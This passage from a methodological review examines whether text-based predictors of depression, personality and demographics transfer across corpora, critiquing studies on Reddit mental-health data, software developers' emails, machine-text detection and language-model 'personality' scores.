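The team wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and used them to collect example posts, mostly from 127 mental health forums on Reddit. They removed posts that described someone else's symptoms, denied the symptom or sounded cheerful. They then trained nine classifiers, one per symptom, and fixed their weights. A second network predicted whether a person was depressed using only what these classifiers extracted from the person's posts, so it could not learn that people who mention a certain game or hobby tend to be in the control group.

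The team compared this design with unrestricted BERT on three Reddit corpora, whose makers chose depressed users and controls in different ways. The depressed users in RSDD and eRisk2018 had disclosed a diagnosis, while TRT compares members of Reddit's depression forum with users of a general question forum. The table shows the AUC for the version that passes on a vector for each symptom.

| Trained on | Tested on | Symptoms only | Unrestricted BERT |
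|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | eRisk2018 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| RSDD | eRisk2018 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| eRisk2018 | RSDD | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| eRisk2018 | TRT | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Average of the six transfers | | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Average within the same corpus | | 0.90 | 0.93 |

BERT's performance fell by 0.13 on average when it was applied to another corpus, and restricting the model to symptoms recovered about 0.03 of that. The restriction also lowered performance by about 0.03 on the training corpus, where the unrestricted model could use shortcuts that worked.

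The benefit looks larger when measured by F1. The restricted model scored higher in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. In the transfer from TRT to eRisk2018, it raised F1 from 0.15 to 0.31 but AUC only from 0.84 to 0.86. BERT ranked those users almost as well, so its low F1 probably came mostly from a badly placed cut-off, which recalibration could have fixed more easily.

The best evidence that the restriction blocks shortcuts is that performance on new data fell when the team loosened it. To the version that passes on only a score for each of nine symptoms, they added a tenth score per post and let the model learn freely what it should measure. On the transfer from TRT to RSDD, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.59, below even BERT's 0.66.

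This approach mainly protects against covariate shift and shortcuts, but it does not protect against concept shift, because a symptom can be a weaker sign of depression in another group. For example, Rai and colleagues found that posts about worthlessness, which is close to one of the nine symptoms, were related to depression differently in Black and White participants.

A personality version would replace symptoms with questionnaire items. *Ask, Answer, and Detect* (2025) uses a language model to answer a personality questionnaire on the writer's behalf, then predicts the traits from the answers. On Essays, with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, its average macro-F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for an earlier system. That was an in-domain test, so it does not show whether the items make predictions work better on new kinds of text. They may help less than symptoms do, because someone who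 can't sleep is likely to say so in a post, but few people write that they are "outgoing, sociable".

### Measuring along an axis of meaning

Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, went further and used no labelled people at all. They turned words with opposite meanings, such as "happy" and "sad", into vectors with a language model. Subtracting the average vector of the negative words from that of the positive words gives an axis running from one meaning to the other. The score of a text with vector x on axis a is

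score = (x · a) / |a|

which measures how far along the axis the text lies. They built other axes in the same way from whole questionnaire items, such as "I felt depressed".

Luongo and colleagues tested the axes on the 145 people whom Gu and colleagues had recruited in January 2024, many of whom answered twice. The table shows correlations with the CES-D, one of the depression questionnaires. Luongo and colleagues adjusted these correlations upwards for noise in the questionnaire, and the table omits their signs.

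| What people wrote | Axis from single words | Axis from CES-D items |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from a list | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Their own words | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| A paragraph, scored as a whole | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| A paragraph, average of its sentences | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A method with no training corpus can still lose most of its accuracy when the form of the text changes. With the word-based axis, the correlation dropped from 0.87 for chosen words to 0.13 for paragraphs. The axis was never fitted to any group of writers, so overfitting to one cannot explain the drop. Scoring each sentence separately repaired part of the loss, probably because a single vector for a paragraph mixes feelings with everything else the writer mentions. These results come from one sample answering direct questions about depression and worry, so they do not show how the method would do on another corpus.

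The team also compared the axes with VADER, a program that scores positive and negative words. The two did about equally well on word lists, but on paragraphs the axes' correlations were 0.22 to 0.28 higher. The comparison is biased towards the axes, because the team picked the best of nine combinations of axis and scoring method but tried VADER only one way.

Semantic projection avoids learning shortcuts from a labelled corpus, but its scores have no natural scale, so users would still need labels to convert them into questionnaire scores. It also assumes that words are equally good evidence in every kind of text. For the Big Five, the closest equivalent would be an axis from "shy" to "outgoing", which could easily measure whether people write about shyness rather than whether they are shy.

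### Style instead of topics

Style seems a promising basis for predictors that transfer, because people use pronouns and punctuation whatever they are writing about. The most direct test concerns political affiliation rather than a personality trait. In *Style over substance*, Holmes, Cribbin and Ferenczi (2023) trained models to classify 8,608 Reddit users by whether they posted in Democratic or Republican forums. They then tested the models on posts that 830 of the same people wrote in two forums unrelated to politics.

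| Features | Political posts | Non-political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Words and general style features | 81.6% | 51.1% |
| Words and style features chosen from psychological theory | 80.9% | 53.9% |

The theory-based features were meant to reflect traits linked to political views, such as a need for certainty. They gave the best result on non-political posts, but they classified only nine more of the 830 people correctly than words alone did, a difference that could easily be chance. Always answering "Republican" would have scored 51.1%. Holmes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two parties' supporters on two of the three groups of theory-based features, and the third differed in the opposite direction from their prediction.

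All three models also used words, so they could learn to rely on political vocabulary whatever style features they had. The experiment therefore shows that adding style features to words is not enough to make a model transfer well, but it did not test how well style features transfer alone.

For traits and mental states, the evidence that style features transfer better is mixed. In the stress study, word categories transferred to Twitter better than topics did, but the categories cover subjects such as work and family as well as style, so the result may not be due to style alone. Koschate and colleagues found that parents who also posted about feminism changed their style between forums. Style features are less affected by changes of subject, but they can still change with the setting.

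### Learning what distinguishes people without trait labels

Few writers have trait labels, so *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) learns a description of each person from unlabelled text, which is plentiful, before using any trait labels. The method gives each writer a vector of 128 numbers and feeds it to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the vector to make that person's posts more probable, and more probable than they would be with another person's vector. A second network learns to estimate the vector for new people, and briefly adjusting the estimate on their posts can improve it.

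Cho and Cheong trained the system on the Kaggle set, Essays and PANDORA together, then tested it on 120 other people from each. Given a person's vector, the language model answered questions such as what they would do at a party where they knew only one guest. Separate scorers, trained on labelled human posts, estimated personality from the answers. As a control, Cho and Cheong repeated the test with another person's vector, chosen at random.

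| Corpus and measure | Own vector | Another person's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, AUC | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Essays, AUC | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| PANDORA, correlation | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The vectors clearly contain information about MBTI types on the Kaggle set, though posts there tend to be about personality types. For the Big Five, the signal was weak with every method tried. With 120 people, a correlation of 0.16 is not clearly different from zero.

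The test used new people, but all three corpora had supplied training texts, so this was not a cross-corpus test either. Cho and Cheong showed that a second language model could use the same vectors after they trained a small adapter, with an AUC of 0.59 on the Kaggle set. This was a transfer between language models, and the texts still came from the same forum.

The method could help with covariate shift, since researchers can include unlabelled texts from any new corpus in training. They would still need labels to find which combinations of the 128 numbers in each vector correspond to extraversion, and those combinations might differ between corpora. None of the ten directions in which people's vectors varied most was significantly related to any MBTI pair, so the vectors mostly describe differences in writing that are unrelated to personality.

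## What the remaining signal can be used for

Several of the better results on new kinds of text were correlations of about 0.2 with people's own questionnaire scores. A predictor with r = 0.2 puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time (by the arcsine formula), compared with 50% for guessing. How useful that is depends on how serious a mistake would be and on whether the errors are random.

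### Choosing individuals

Suppose a company has texts by 1,000 people and picks the 100 with the highest predicted extraversion. The table shows how extraverted those 100 would really be, assuming that predicted and true scores follow a joint bell curve.

| Among the 100 people picked | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in the top tenth | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| Truly below average | 50 | 36 | 23 |
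| Truly in the bottom tenth | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Average true score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

At r = 0.2, the predictor misses 83 of the 100 most extraverted people, and more than a third of the people it picks are less extraverted than average. Knowing someone's predicted score also does very little to narrow down their true score. It multiplies the standard deviation of their possible true scores by √(1 − r²), a reduction of 2% at r = 0.2 and 8% at r = 0.4.

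A weak predictor is more useful when someone will check its choices. A researcher who wants to interview 100 people from the top tenth on a trait would have to give a questionnaire to about 1,000 people chosen at random. If she gave it only to people with predicted scores in the top tenth, she would need about 580 questionnaires at r = 0.2 and 375 at r = 0.4. She would waste one questionnaire on each person the predictor wrongly selected, whereas someone could lose a job because of an employer's mistake.

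The table also assumes that the predictor treats all writers alike. Suppose half of the 1,000 people wrote on a platform where the usual style raises every prediction by half a standard deviation. About 71 of the 100 people picked would come from that half, even if the two halves were equally extraverted.

### Comparing groups

Random errors cancel out in an average, so a weak predictor can in principle compare large groups. Suppose two groups differ by d standard deviations in true extraversion. If all scores are in standard deviations, the expected difference between their average predictions is

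r × d + b

where b is the gap that comes from how the groups write and not from how extraverted they are. If b is zero, a predictor with r = 0.2 turns a true difference of 0.5 into a predicted difference of 0.1. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people per group, compared with 63 for a questionnaire. Researchers who collect social media posts can often find that many people.

Adding people does not reduce the style gap b. If two groups are equally extraverted but b is 0.1, a comparison of 10,000 people per group will show a difference about seven times its standard error. A researcher who assumed that b was zero would infer a true difference of b/r, which is half a standard deviation when r is 0.2. Small style gaps therefore matter more when the predictor is weak.

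Comparisons between platforms are especially risky because everyone on a platform shares its habits and format. Koschate and colleagues found that the same people's scores on a style measure differed by about one standard deviation between two sections of Mumsnet, so a gap of 0.1 between two separate sites is plausible. Researchers can measure b by scoring people who write on both platforms, or remove it by recalibrating on labelled people from each.

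Occupations raise the same problem. Novikov and colleagues report that Kern's team found high predicted openness and low predicted agreeableness among top contributors to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The team could tell ten professions apart from the predicted profiles with more than 70% accuracy. This shows that people in different jobs tweet differently, which could be true even if their personalities were the same.

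### Software developers and a change of tool

*A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (Calefato et al., 2019) applied IBM Personality Insights, a commercial tool trained on Twitter posts, to emails by 211 developers in the Apache family of open-source projects. The team had no questionnaire scores, but expected that averaging over hundreds of developers would offset the noise in the predicted scores and reveal real associations. Developers with higher predicted openness were more likely to have contributed code.

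In *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research*, Calefato and Lanubile (2021) checked IBM's tool and three others against questionnaires. The other tools were a set of formulas based on LIWC word categories, a model trained on Essays and a model trained on the 250-user myPersonality sample. The researchers invited 1,000 Apache developers to answer 20 questions and received 50 valid responses. Each developer's emails came to about 1,100 words after cleaning.

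Of the 19 correlations with the questionnaire, 14 were negative, and the average was −0.05. One tool gave every developer the same neuroticism score, so it had no correlation for that trait. With 50 people, a single test could easily miss a true correlation of 0.2, but if the tools typically reached 0.2, the average of all 19 would almost certainly be positive. The tools didn't agree with each other either. The highest correlation between any two on the same trait was 0.34. The text cleaning may have caused part of the failure, because it removed common words that LIWC relies on, such as "I" and "not".

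Calefato and Lanubile then repeated a study by Iyer and colleagues, who had used IBM's tool on data from 501,327 proposed code changes to test whether a developer's personality affects the chance that a project accepts their changes. Calefato and Lanubile rebuilt the dataset and, before adding any personality scores, got almost the same results as Iyer's team. They then used LIWC-based scores in place of IBM's. The table gives the odds ratios, where a value above 1 means acceptance became more likely as the predicted trait rose.

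| Trait of the developer proposing the change | IBM scores | LIWC-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Extraversion | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.97 (not significant) | 0.81 |

The two tools gave highly significant results in opposite directions for conscientiousness and extraversion, so at least one tool must be wrong about each trait. With half a million proposals, the results had almost no random error, but they still had each tool's systematic errors. Openness was the only trait with a significant effect in the same direction for both tools, and that agreement could come from a shared bias.

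A positive correlation with a trait does not guarantee that a predicted score will relate to outcomes as the trait does. If the trait correlates with an outcome at q, the predicted score's correlation with that outcome can lie anywhere between

rq − √((1 − r²)(1 − q²)) and rq + √((1 − r²)(1 − q²))

For r = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the correlation can be anywhere from −0.87 to 0.99. It would be 0.06 if the prediction errors were unrelated to the outcome. Real discrepancies are usually much smaller than this range allows. Novikov and colleagues cite a collection of published results on pairs of measures that correlated at 0.3. In 45% of these cases, the two measures' correlations with an outcome differed by less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 could still reverse the sign of a correlation of 0.06.

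### Whether predicted traits still behave like traits

Big Five scores should describe five fairly separate characteristics, but predicted scores overlap more than questionnaire scores do. Bleidorn and Hopwood noted this for Facebook users, and Novikov and colleagues found the same in two further studies. In those studies, a predicted trait often correlated more strongly with other predicted traits than with the questionnaire score for the same trait.

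The overlap arises because models for different traits rely on the same limited evidence. Suppose a text reveals only how cheerful the writer is. Extraversion and low neuroticism both go with cheerfulness, so a model trained on either trait will learn to detect it. Predictions of extraversion and neuroticism will then be almost perfectly negatively correlated, even if the traits themselves are only weakly related.

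Calefato and colleagues examined the overlap with principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of their variation. Two components accounted for 72% of the variation in the developers' five predicted traits. Two components would account for 40% if the traits were unrelated, and 51% if every pair correlated at 0.19, the average for the Facebook users' questionnaires.

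The number of components is less worrying than their makeup, because questionnaire scores also tend to form two broad groups. People who score high on conscientiousness in questionnaires usually score lower on neuroticism, but in IBM's scores for the developers the two traits rose together, with a correlation of 0.58. When Calefato and Lanubile repeated the analysis with LIWC-based scores, two components accounted for 87% of the variation, and conscientiousness and neuroticism were at opposite ends of one of them. The relationship between the two traits therefore depended on the tool. Neither tool's scores matched the 50 developers' questionnaires, so these patterns are weak evidence about developers' personalities.

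### Mental health forums

Aragón, Fernandez-Pichel and Losada (2026), in *Personality Traits and Demographics Analysis in Online Mental Health Discourse*, trained predictors on PANDORA and applied them to the eRisk collections. These contain posts by people who had disclosed anorexia, depression, a gambling disorder or self-harm, with 134 to 348 people per condition and much larger control groups. Their best model used single words and two-word phrases. In cross-validation on PANDORA, its correlations ranged from 0.23 for neuroticism to 0.33 for extraversion. Both corpora come from Reddit, so they differ mainly in their writers and topics.

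Compared with the controls, people in most of the condition groups had higher predicted neuroticism and agreeableness and lower predicted extraversion and conscientiousness. The team treats the results for neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness as consistent with clinical research. The higher agreeableness was unexpected, and they suggest that people in support communities are friendlier to each other. (Their concluding summary instead mentions lower agreeableness in the gambling and self-harm groups.)

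The eRisk collections have no personality labels, so nobody could check the trait predictions directly, but the team did check predicted gender. For each condition, two people read the posts of the five users the model rated most likely to be male and the five it rated most likely to be female. The model was right for 80% to 100% of them. The test covered about 40 users, chosen because the model was most confident about them. The team also found that predicted age and gender matched known patterns, such as the higher proportion of women among people with anorexia.

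Gender differences between the groups may also explain some of the personality results. The model classified 76% of the anorexia group as female but only 9% of its controls. The figures were 58% and 13% for depression, and 68% and 14% for self-harm. On questionnaires, women score higher on average than men in both neuroticism and agreeableness. If the gender difference in neuroticism were half a standard deviation, gender alone would raise the anorexia group's average a third of a standard deviation above its controls'. The gambling group had fewer predicted women than its controls, and it was the only group the team didn't list as having higher neuroticism. But its agreeableness was still higher than its controls', so gender can't explain all of the results.

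The topic of the posts could also explain the higher neuroticism scores. Words about anxiety and low mood probably raise predicted neuroticism, and people who write about their illness use them often. Researchers could test both explanations by removing all posts about mental health and then comparing each group with controls of the same predicted age and gender. The published results show that people who disclosed these conditions wrote more like neurotic PANDORA users than the controls did. The team would need questionnaire scores from at least some of the eRisk users to show that the people who disclosed were more neurotic.

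Aragón and colleagues also used predicted gender to look for bias in systems that detect these conditions. The systems detected anorexia and self-harm more accurately in users the gender model classified as female. This could be a real bias against men. But if the gender model classifies users as female because they write typical posts about eating disorders, the "female" group will contain the most typical cases, which any system would detect more easily. Comparing accuracy by self-reported gender would settle the question.

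### Telling machine text from human text

Trait estimates can be useful even if they don't measure traits, provided researchers can check the final answer. In *The Consistent Lack of Variance of Psychological Factors Expressed by LLMs*, Varadarajan, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used such estimates to tell human text from text by language models such as GPT-4. They applied existing models, trained mostly on social media, to estimate 13 characteristics of each text's supposed writer, including age, gender, empathy and the Big Five. A program then sorted the texts into two clusters without labels showing which were human. They labelled the more varied cluster "human", on the theory that language models write like an average person.

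The team measured success by F1 for the machine class. When half the texts come from machines, labeling every text "machine" gives an F1 of 0.67, so several of the reported scores are less impressive than they look. The last column below converts the reported precision and recall into approximate accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Kind of text | F1 | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.81 | 80% |
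| Essays in English | 0.78 | 75% |
| Books | 0.66 | 64% |
| News | 0.68 | 61% |
| Hotel reviews | 0.59 | 60% |
| Essays translated from Arabic | 0.63 | 60% |
| Wikipedia | 0.54 | 53% |
| Reddit | 0.65 | 50% |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.65 | 50% |

The method worked fairly well on film reviews and English essays. It failed on Reddit posts, where it labelled nearly everything as machine text, even though the trait models were trained on social media. Clustering the texts by the frequencies of 10,000 words worked much better on abstracts and Wikipedia, with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.86, but worse on both sets of essays and on Reddit.

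Varadarajan and colleagues knew which texts were human, so they could test detection directly on every kind of text. Their results support using trait estimates as one source of evidence in some genres. The results don't establish that language models express an average personality, because other properties of the texts could also narrow the range of predicted scores. For example, longer texts give less noisy estimates, so scores will vary less across uniformly long texts than across a mixture of long and short ones. In six of the nine comparisons, the team used GPT-4 text produced by always choosing the most probable next word, which reduces variety. Newer models or other settings could give different results.

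### Scoring the "personality" of language models

In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022), Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula tried to measure the personality of language models. They prompted models such as GPT-2 with 50 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and used a classifier to turn the written responses into trait scores. The classifier had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To score a social media post for openness, for instance, it would estimate whether the post implies the sentence "This post reflects a high level of openness".

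Like a prompted language model, this classifier was not trained on trait labels. It could still confuse a topic with a trait, for example by treating any mention of art as a sign of openness. Karra and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar scores, based on people's written answers to questionnaire items, agreed well with those people's questionnaires. That study used human writing, whereas GPT-2 often drifts off topic or contradicts itself, and the classifier may respond differently to such text.

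Karra and colleagues also scored the models' training data, hypothesizing that a model's responses reflect the traits in the text it learned from. A match between a model and its data would show that the classifier scores similar writing similarly, which it would do whether or not the scores measured personality. A language model also has no questionnaire result independent of the text it produces, so it is unclear what the correct score would be. It would be more informative to test whether a model's scores stay the same under different prompts and predict its behavior in other tasks. For instance, a model that scored high on agreeableness should concede more often in negotiations.

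Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, measured models' traits with a multiple-choice personality test instead of the classifier. They trained 11 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on different mixtures of text, such as legal or biomedical documents, and compared each version's trait scores with its results on knowledge and reasoning questions. They report that versions with lower scores on social traits did better on complex reasoning, and that training text with more commands led to higher extraversion scores.

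With 11 versions, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and comparing five traits with 14 groups of questions gives 70 chances to find one that does. The training text could also have affected the personality answers and the reasoning independently. The original model beat all 11 versions on 11 of the 14 groups of questions, so the extra training usually lowered accuracy. The link between commands and extraversion scores suggests that the personality test partly measures the style of the training text. People's answers to such a test have known links to their behaviour, but researchers would have to establish those links separately for language models.
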